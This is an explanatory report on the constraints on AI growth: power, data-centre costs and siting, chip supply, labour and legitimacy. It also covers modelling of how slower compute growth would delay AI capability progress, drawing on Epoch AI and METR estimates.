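# What could slow or shape AI growth: power, data-centre siting, data labour, regulation of agents, and the influence of investors

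## What does AI growth depend on, and what can limit it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data. Companies have improved them largely by giving them more computing power, which at the present scale requires specialised chips, buildings to house them, electricity, land, permits, builders and a lot of money. The models also need material that people have written, labelled or ranked. A shortage of any of these, or a refusal by whoever controls it, could slow AI growth. Whether it would depends on how easily companies can solve the problem by spending more or building somewhere else.

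### Compute, chips and gigawatts

Compute is the amount of calculation available to an AI developer. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single sum like those done on a pocket calculator. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that training a recent leading model, or building it from data, takes around 10^26 operations. If everyone on Earth did one each second, that would take about 400 million years. Running the finished model for users is called inference. A chatbot reply takes something like 100 trillion operations, a trillionth of the training run, but replies add up because ChatGPT alone has about a billion users. AI agents, which work through many steps in software on a user's behalf, process and write more text, so each request takes more compute.

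Most of the chips that do this work are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Google and Amazon also design their own. Most of the figures below are estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, which accounts for differences in chip speed by converting all chips into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. The unit compares specifications, and real performance can differ.

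A data centre packs these chips into racks. One rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes and about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. These racks produce so much heat in a small space that they need liquid cooling. The cooling, networking and other equipment use more than half of the site's electricity.

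People in the industry measure the size of a data centre in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a rate of electricity use equal to one billion watts, which Quartz (2026) equates with the output of a large nuclear power plant. The figure given for a data centre may be its IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, or its facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads and is 20 to 50 percent higher. Many apparent disagreements about the size of a data centre come from mixing the two.

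OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable models, but they own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They use money from investors and customers to rent compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The cloud company, or a developer working for it, finds the land and power, constructs the building and orders the chips. Google and Meta do all of this themselves. Once the chips are running, a lab divides them between research and serving users. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between the two, and Ostrovsky's figures for three developers put the final training run at less than a quarter of their spending on research compute. A lab that runs short of compute can therefore cut experiments or limit customers' usage before it has to give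 up a training run.

### How much there is, and how fast it grows

At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips would have needed about 30 gigawatts to all run at full power at once, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI calculated that figure by multiplying the number of chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to account for everything else in the building. The figure measures capacity. Actual consumption was lower, because chips don't all run at full power at the same time and some had been delivered but not yet switched on.

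The largest data-centre sites now exceed one gigawatt of IT power. The table below lists the top five in late November 2026, by Epoch AI's estimates. The last column shows compute divided by power.

| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
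| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by compute, because it gets about a third less computation from each megawatt than its rivals do. Amazon fills its sites with its own chips. The order at the top is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI expects only about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

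Growth has been very fast on both measures, though faster for compute than for power. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, Epoch AI found. The record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The gap between the two rates is worth working out:

- Compute: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times a year.
- Power: 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3 times a year.
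- Compute per watt: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4 times a year, a gain of roughly 40 percent.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the same answer from a separate measurement of the chips themselves, whose efficiency rose 40 percent a year, doubling about every two years. The data are less precise than this close match suggests. When Epoch AI reran the compute trend with random errors added to the size and date of each site, most results showed compute growing between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. If power growth stayed at 2.3 times a year, the low end would mean no efficiency gain, while the high end would mean compute per watt more than doubled every year.

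Still, by this estimate, a power shortage could slow the growth of computing capacity drastically without stopping it. If the largest site could never draw more power than it does now, but its owner kept replacing old chips with the newest ones, its compute would still grow by about 40 percent a year. It would double every two years, instead of every seven months as it does now.

The size of the largest AI data centre also grows unevenly. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Meta's Hyperion would bring the record back to its trend. A year with little growth in the record therefore doesn't prove that a resource has run out.

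### What a gigawatt costs

A typical site with one gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to a May 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated the upfront cost at $44 billion, made up of $30 billion for computing hardware (mostly chips and the servers around them) and $14 billion for the building, cooling, electrical equipment, labour and land.

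The inputs that Epoch AI published for the newer model imply a similar split. The model converts each purchase into a yearly charge, which is 24 percent of the price for servers and networking and 13 percent for the longer-lived building. The whole site costs $8.5 billion a year, or $7.6 billion excluding running costs. If *s* is the price of the computing hardware and *f* is the price of the rest, in billions of dollars, then *s* + *f* = 38 and 0.24*s* + 0.13*f* = 7.6. This gives about $24 billion for the hardware and $14 billion for the rest, so a gigawatt site without its computers costs around $14 billion on either estimate.

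The broker Bernstein estimated the total cost of data-centre capacity at about $35 billion per gigawatt, well below the $50 to 60 billion that Nvidia has quoted, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein thought Nvidia was probably including the cost of later, more expensive generations of chips.

A gigawatt site spends about $0.6 billion a year on electricity, only some 7 percent of its yearly cost. This estimate uses the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and its assumption that the equipment runs at 71 percent of capacity. Doubling the price of electricity would make the compute about 7 percent more expensive. The lifespan of the servers matters far more, since the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if they last only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. These figures are for grid power, and a site that builds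 its own power plant would probably cost more.

### When one input sets the pace

A company needs all of these inputs at once. One with money for 1 gigawatt, permits for 2, chips for 0.9 and a grid connection for 0.5 can run only 0.5 gigawatts, the smallest of the four, and buying more chips won't change that. Electricity is its binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits growth. If the utility offers another 0.3 gigawatts, the company can use all of it, but if the utility offers another 0.6, the company can use only 0.4, because chips become the binding constraint at 0.9.

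Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's problem was no longer the supply of chips but a lack of "warm shells", finished buildings with power ready to use, as TechRadar reported in *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*. In *What if we run out of capacity*, the investor Tunguz dates the remark to October 2025 and notes that Sam Altman had said eight months earlier that OpenAI was out of GPUs. By late summer 2026, chips were again the worry. Nvidia indicated that world production of its chips and systems could fall about $100 billion short of demand in the following year, according to Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*. As the seller, Nvidia has reasons to talk up demand, so the size of that gap deserves some caution. The shortage can move back and forth between chips and powered buildings, and two companies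 can face different shortages in the same month.

The toy example is too strict in treating the inputs as fixed, because companies can to some extent substitute one for another. A more efficient chip does more computing with the same power, and an on-site gas turbine can supply power where there is no grid connection. These substitutes require extra money or time, so a shortage that looks like an absolute limit often raises costs instead.

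### Slower, dearer or somewhere else

A limit on building can have three different effects, which public debate tends to conflate. It can slow growth, so that less compute is running on a given date than there would have been without the limit. It can make compute more expensive without reducing or delaying it. Or it can move construction to another county, state or country, where the same compute is built at about the same cost.

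Nadella's idle chips are an example of slowed growth. In the cost model above, the hardware for one gigawatt costs nearly $6 billion a year, about ten times as much as the site's electricity, so a developer with chips in storage would pay a very high price for power rather than wait a year. Ostrovsky similarly concludes that US operators who can afford the chips can probably afford the power. Higher prices can still slow growth when budgets are tight. If a gigawatt costs 10 percent more and the budget doesn't change, the company builds about 9 percent less.

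AI data centres have more freedom over location than most heavy industry because their output travels by cable. A signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words, so users would hardly notice the distance. Developers can therefore build where power is available and permits are easy to get. Epoch AI finds that many of the largest American projects are in the Midwest and the South, where natural gas is plentiful and regulation is lighter. If no single site can supply enough electricity, a company can split one training job between several linked sites.

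Data-centre developers have fewer options abroad than within the United States. Epoch AI calculated that 30 gigawatts would take up about 5 percent of power generation in the United States and 2.5 percent in China, but 25 percent in Japan, 50 percent in France and 90 percent in the United Kingdom. A project refused by one county in Texas can usually move elsewhere, but few other countries' grids could power the projects displaced if the whole United States refused them.

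### Permissions, people and legitimacy

Chips, transformers, turbines and power lines are physical limits on AI growth. Factories can make more of them, given orders and time, and high prices help. Developers also need permission to build. A county board can refuse to rezone farmland, and a state can decline to issue an air permit, however much equipment the developer has waiting. Rules on the use of AI limit growth indirectly. If a law keeps AI agents out of some kind of work, planned data centres may still all open on schedule, but AI labs earn less from that work and have less to spend on later ones.

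The supply of human labour can also limit AI growth. Stargate Abilene had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. Other people do data labour, which means writing, labelling, ranking and checking the material that developers use to train and test models. Companies can attract more workers by paying more, just as they can get more chips, but some skills take years to learn, and workers can organise or quit.

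AI growth also depends on legitimacy, meaning acceptance by the people whom the building and the work affect. Permits, votes and willing workers all depend on it, so a loss of acceptance can tighten several limits on growth at once, and a company that checks those limits one by one will underestimate the risk. Developers can also erode acceptance while solving another problem. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, xAI (now SpaceXAI) avoided a long wait for power by installing gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, and had the site running in 122 days. University of Tennessee researchers, whose analysis Ostrovsky cites, found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate lung disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods.

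## How much would slower compute growth slow AI progress?

If the leading AI developers could add compute only half as fast as they do now, their models would still improve. They would keep using the chips they already rent, and researchers would keep making algorithmic progress, which means getting more capable models from the same compute. The size of the slowdown depends mostly on how researchers find better methods. If they need large experiments, a compute shortage would slow algorithmic progress as well as training. If they mainly need good ideas, from people or AI, better software could make up for much of the missing hardware.

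### Progress measured in hours of work

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI model completes with 50 percent success. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the software tasks that take a person an hour. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Requiring 80 percent success gives shorter horizons for the same agent.

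Compute also grew exponentially in those years, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to the horizon if that growth slowed. Their argument uses four quantities:

- *Y* is the time horizon.
- *C* is the compute that goes into training.
- *E* is the compute that goes into experiments with new methods.
- *A* is the efficiency of the methods. If *A* doubles, each operation does the work of two.

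The first equation ties the horizon to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by efficiency:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Twice the compute and twice the efficiency therefore have the same effect. The second equation, which comes from the economics of research, gives the speed at which efficiency improves:

speed of improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experimental compute helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* turns the speed into a growth rate, proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. That rate can hold steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run:

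growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*

If experiments stop getting bigger, in other words, efficiency gains gradually dry up. The last step adds the two sources of effective compute together. Let *k* be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 percent, and suppose that training and experiments keep constant shares of a lab's research compute. Then:

growth of *Y* = *k* × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

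Since the horizon and research compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, *k* must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues put *k* at about 0.454, which means that ten times the effective compute lengthens the horizon 2.8 times. They take λ/β to be about 0.95, from earlier work on OpenAI. If research compute grows fourfold a year, these numbers give a doubling time of 6.8 months, close to the figure of seven. The match is only rough, because the earlier work counted human researchers as a second input when estimating λ/β.

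### The test and the forecast

Whitfill and colleagues checked the first equation on two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes, which differ in training compute but share the same methods. If *k* is constant, a graph of the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should be a straight line with the same slope for each family. They tested the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other time horizons from benchmark scores.

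A single slope fitted the 30 data points well. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, the shared slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The line flattened slightly at the top, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of data, which was too little for the largest one. Correcting for that raised the R² to 0.949.

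The paper does not present this as decisive, since it rests on two families and some flattening remained. The test also shows only how the horizon responds to training compute when methods stay fixed. It does not show whether new methods depend on experimental compute, which is the disputed part of the argument.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. With this slowdown, agents that can complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the past trend continued. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

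The stricter milestone is delayed more because less of the progress towards it falls in the years of fast growth. Allowing for the flattening raises the projected delay for one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability from two years to seven, because each further gain then needs more compute than the last.

### What halving the growth does to a date

Growth here means compound growth. If a lab's compute quadruples every year, halving its growth means compute doubles every year, so a fourfold increase takes two years instead of one. If the horizon had been doubling every seven months, it would now double every 14 months.

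A tenfold gain takes 3.32 doublings (2^3.32 ≈ 10), or 23 months at the old pace and 47 at the new one. Counting from December 2026, a tenfold gain due in November 2028 would slip to October 2030. Because the new pace is half the old one, the delay equals the time the gain would have taken at the old pace, counted from the start of the slowdown. Later milestones therefore slip further, and a hundredfold gain would be almost four years late.

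A milder slowdown may be more likely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The leading labs' compute can grow faster than the world's stock only until they use most of it. If their growth then fell from fourfold to threefold a year, the same rule would stretch the doubling time from seven months to 8.8, and the tenfold gain would arrive about six months late. The labs' budgets show little sign of such a slowdown so far. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, November 2026) puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year.

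### The trend has already moved

The seven-month doubling time is now out of date. Progress on METR's horizon measure sped up by about 40 percent in October 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Progress on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. If seven months describes the earlier period, a 40 percent faster pace means doubling every five months. Halving compute growth would then lengthen the doubling time to ten months, and a tenfold gain would take 33 months instead of 17.

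Time horizons are also already longer than the old trend predicted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, so a one-month horizon was at most 3.4 doublings away. Even at seven months per doubling, models would reach it by early 2028, about a year before the 2029 date on the old trend.

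METR could give only a minimum because 16 hours was near the limit of what its tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. A future slowdown could be hard to see in METR's statistic for a while.

The acceleration also fits poorly with the rule that horizon growth follows compute growth. OpenAI's computing power grew at about the same rate in 2024 and 2025, yet progress across the field sped up around the time that labs introduced reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Labs also put more effort into reinforcement learning around then, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A change of method seems to have sped up progress without a matching jump in compute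 growth.

Something similar may have happened again in 2026. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly each model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in 2022 to 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, so training on more code could account for part of the drop. Bigger training runs and better methods are the other obvious possible causes.

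### How much of the progress comes from better methods?

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually give the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year, and they vary a lot. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a factor of about 3.5, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 2 to 37. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimate a factor of about six.

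*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a far higher figure. A critic replied that a few wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive that result, because their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods and later developers could match them with much less. The figure is useful for estimating how soon a smaller company can match a leading model, but it gives little idea of how fast the best methods improve, which is what matters for a slowdown at the frontier.

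Better methods may matter more inside the labs than outsiders assumed. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, though a commenter there points out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

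Better methods can account for most AI progress and still depend on compute, because the experiments behind them use so much of it. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by You's figures. If its final training runs stayed fairly small, most of that compute must have gone into experiments and serving customers.

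The table shows how much this dependence matters. In the last three rows, the doubling time starts at seven months and compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year. The second row applies the compute-only equations. The third uses a variant, discussed below, in which human researchers also contribute. In the last row, methods keep improving sixfold a year regardless of compute.

| Case | Doubling time (months) | Tenfold gain (months) |
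|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 7 | 23 |
| New methods depend only on compute | 14 | 47 |
| New methods depend on compute and human researchers | 13 | 42 |
| New methods don't depend on compute | 9 | 30 |

The delay is almost two years in the second row and just over six months in the last. Finding out whether methods would keep improving without more compute would narrow this range much more than finding out whether they improve threefold or sixfold a year.

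### What past discoveries needed

There is some historical evidence that good methods can be developed with little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the paper that introduced each one. The Transformer, the network design used in nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

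Barnett then asked how many of these discoveries could still have been made under a cap on compute. About half could have been made with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. The share is also about half under a limit of eight H100 chips per researcher. From this, Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

That conclusion goes further than the data support. Published papers mostly leave out failed attempts, and they often leave out the larger runs that show whether an idea still works at scale. Barnett acknowledges both problems and notes that the data also lack secret methods from closed labs. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute behind each one has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be around 10^24 operations. One such experiment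 would still be small compared with a frontier training run, but labs have many ideas to try, and failed experiments use compute too. However, researchers who were short of compute would probably run smaller experiments and stop bad ones sooner.

Some methods also help more in larger training runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes much of the past gain to the switch from older networks to the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher who measured only at the larger size would credit the whole fourfold gain to the algorithm, though most of it would vanish without the growth in compute. Past rates of algorithmic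 progress may therefore overstate what better algorithms could achieve without more compute. Davidson thinks the overstatement is small, guessing that AI companies measure their progress every few months, during which the scale of training changes little.

### Could AI researchers make up the difference?

The number of human researchers can't grow fast enough to make up for slower compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues added research staff to their equations, using an estimate that labour accounts for about two thirds of the research input and a growth rate for OpenAI's staff of 1.6 times a year. Halving compute growth then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent, compared with 50 percent when staff were left out.

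The number of AI agents doing research could grow much faster than the number of human researchers. In the same equations, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, total research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep the horizon on its old path. No lab could hire that fast, but AI labour might conceivably grow at that rate for a time. Davidson and others study the extreme case, a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems repeatedly improve the methods that produce better AI researchers, on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their main equations rule this out by assumption.

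METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for such a speed-up inside one lab. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviews, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

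The doubling is uncertain. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks were treated, and including other labs' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI helps but disputes how much of the acceleration it explains. If researchers become more productive, a lab has reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling the pace of progress then takes about 3.5 times as much labour if compute is fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. After accounting for the extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration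 to AI. METR ruled out training compute as an explanation, but that is only part of the compute a lab uses for research, so both findings can be right.

The answer changes again if progress depends on how much compute a lab has, more than on how fast the total grows. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If *K* is total compute and *x* the share that goes to research, then:

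pace of progress = research productivity × (*x* × *K*)^½

The pace of research is proportional to the square root of research compute, so quadrupling compute only doubles the pace, and a lab that loses three quarters of its compute still works at half its previous pace. Research productivity rises tenfold over the period, because better AI models do better research.

In Gan's baseline, total compute doubles every six months and the whole period takes 18 months. If compute doubles every 12 months instead, which halves its growth rate, solving the equation gives about 22.5 months. If compute doesn't grow at all, the period takes about 32 months. Under the proportional rule, halving the growth rate would have doubled the time, and without any growth, progress would gradually have slowed to a stop.

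Help from AI researchers explains part of the difference. If research productivity stayed at its starting level, the same progress would take 30 months with normal compute growth and 42 with half that growth, a delay of about 40 percent instead of 25. Most of the remaining gap arises because the stock of chips keeps producing results, in a model where ideas don't become harder to find. Gan describes the settings as illustrative, and the 18 months come from a scenario, so the calculation shows that a modest delay is possible, not that it is likely.

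The effect of slower compute growth also depends on whether AI's contribution to research compounds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares the boost that each improvement gives to later research with the rate at which research gets harder. If the ratio is above one, gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below one, they shrink. In the simplest version, adding compute speeds up both sides equally and doesn't change the ratio, so a shortage would slow a self-amplifying process without ending it. But Burtsev counts only the gains that survive testing and reach the next model. If AI agents produce ideas faster than the available chips can test them, fewer gains reach the next model, and a severe enough shortage could push the ratio below one.

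This evidence suggests that the proportional rule is a reasonable upper estimate of the delay for a lab that still relies mainly on human researchers, unless returns to compute are already falling. The likely delay shrinks as AI takes over more of the research, but probably not to zero, because experiments and the AI systems doing research both need chips.

### Running short for training or for users

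All of these estimates concern research compute. Whitfill and colleagues leave out the compute that serves customers. A shortage of that compute leaves the finished model just as capable, but fewer people can use it, or they pay more, wait longer and run into usage limits. A shortage of training compute delays the next model without affecting users of the current one.

A lab that gives customers more of its compute has less for improving its models. In Gan's baseline, half of a lab's compute goes to making models more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Suppose demand pushed the customers' share up to 60 percent while total compute and the safety share stayed the same. Capabilities research would then get 35 percent of the total, which is 30 percent less compute than before, and by the square-root formula its pace would fall by about 16 percent. To keep its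 research share at half, the lab would have to turn away paying customers, whose money helps to buy the next batch of chips.

Serving models is the easier place to save compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity grew only 2.6 times, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as the year before. The same improvement means that AI agents that do research need less compute, and a lab could use some of the saved compute for experiments.

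The two uses have also become harder to separate. Developers now get better answers by letting a model use more compute on each question. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits this technique with particularly large gains on complex reasoning tasks. When compute for users is scarce, a lab may have to ration this extra thinking, and the model most people use will then be weaker than the one that achieved the record scores.

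## How fast can chips and data centres be supplied?

A lab can reserve a few hundred cloud chips within days. Buying tens of thousands of its own takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. Edelman and Ho (Epoch AI, 2025) argued that these lead times would slow the growth of compute, because each increase in scale requires something that takes longer to build.

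### Longer waits at each scale

| What a lab has to arrange | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Close to zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
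| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On these figures, every tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait. That alone wouldn't slow growth if investors were willing to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, but Edelman and Ho think the returns are too uncertain for that. They expect investors to pay for one expansion, see what the resulting models earn, and only then pay for the next, so longer construction times also delay the decision to fund the next expansion.

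Their best-known number is a delay of about five years for a trillion-dollar stock of compute. They valued OpenAI's stock in 2025 at over $15 billion and its growth at 2.2-fold a year, a pace that reaches a trillion dollars after 5.3 years, in late 2030. A simple calculation shows how longer waits push the date back. Suppose growth comes in steps of 2.2-fold and the first step takes a year. A 2.2-fold rise is about a third of a tenfold rise on a logarithmic scale, so each step takes about a third of a year longer than the one before:

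- $15 billion to $33 billion: 1.0 year
- $33 billion to $73 billion: 1.3 years
- $73 billion to $160 billion: 1.7 years
- $160 billion to $351 billion: 2.0 years
- $351 billion to $773 billion: 2.4 years
- $773 billion to $1 trillion: 0.9 years, part of a sixth step

The steps total 9.3 years and end in late 2034, close to their date of about 2035. But Edelman and Ho concede that a tenfold rise might add only four months instead of a year, in which case the same steps would end in early 2032.

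### Growth has sped up so far

Spending has since grown faster than the 2.2-fold rate the forecast started from. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. If each step is threefold, the calculation above gives a trillion dollars at the end of 2031, even with the waits getting longer. Recent spending is only a weak test of the forecast, because the forecast has hardly any slowdown in its first year.

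Building times have been fairly close to earlier estimates. Colossus 2 passed one gigawatt of IT power within 21 months of February 2025, when Epoch AI's timeline for the site begins. Stargate Abilene, where construction began in 2024, was meant to reach 1.2 gigawatts in 2026. In late November it had 824 megawatts of IT power, which corresponds to between 1.0 and 1.2 gigawatts for the whole facility, so it was at or near its target. In 2025, Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects completion in 2028.

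The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that investors wait for one site to earn money before building the next. Meta had begun work on Hyperion by December 2024, ten months before the first chips came on at Prometheus, its earlier and smaller site, according to build dates published by Epoch AI. When projects overlap like this, a long lead time delays the first result but needn't reduce the growth rate afterwards. It does make mistakes more expensive, since a company has to guess demand three years ahead instead of one. A shortage of money hasn't yet forced companies to be more cautious either. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

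The largest site is expected to stop getting bigger for a while, which looks more like the slowdown Edelman and Ho had in mind. But Epoch AI projects that the record will then jump to 3.5 million H100-equivalents at Cedar Rapids in November 2027. If lead times were really slowing growth, Cedar Rapids would miss that projection.

### The 2024 study of limits to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

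| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Minimum time for steps that must run in order | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

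The conclusion was that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. Power would run short first, then chips.

A run that size would need about 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI started from the 27 megawatts needed to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and multiplied by 5,000 for the larger run. It then divided by 24 because it expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to halve the power needed, and training to last three times as long.

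The study's power forecast now looks cautious. It expected American AI data centres to have about 30 gigawatts by 2030. AI chips worldwide needed about that much at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. That suggests the country already had over 20 gigawatts by then. Single campuses are also well within the range the study expected. Colossus 2 has passed one gigawatt, and Microsoft plans 2.3 gigawatts of IT power at Fairwater Wisconsin by mid-2028.

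In theory, chip supply is also on course. The world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, two thirds of them in that year. If yearly sales kept growing 2.5-fold, the total would be near 900 million by the end of 2029, and a developer with an eighth of them would have the study's central estimate of 100 million. But running all 900 million would take at least 270 gigawatts of IT power, even if efficiency kept improving by 40 percent a year. The United States generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023. The study's ranking of power as a tighter constraint than chips still looks right through 2029.

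Nobody has tested the other two limits, data and latency. The data limit is the stock of text, images and video that models can learn from. The latency limit exists because a model must process each batch of data one layer after another, and adding chips helps only up to a point. The lowest estimates for both limits are far above current practice. For data, the lowest estimate is 600 times the 10^26 operations used to train a recent leading model.

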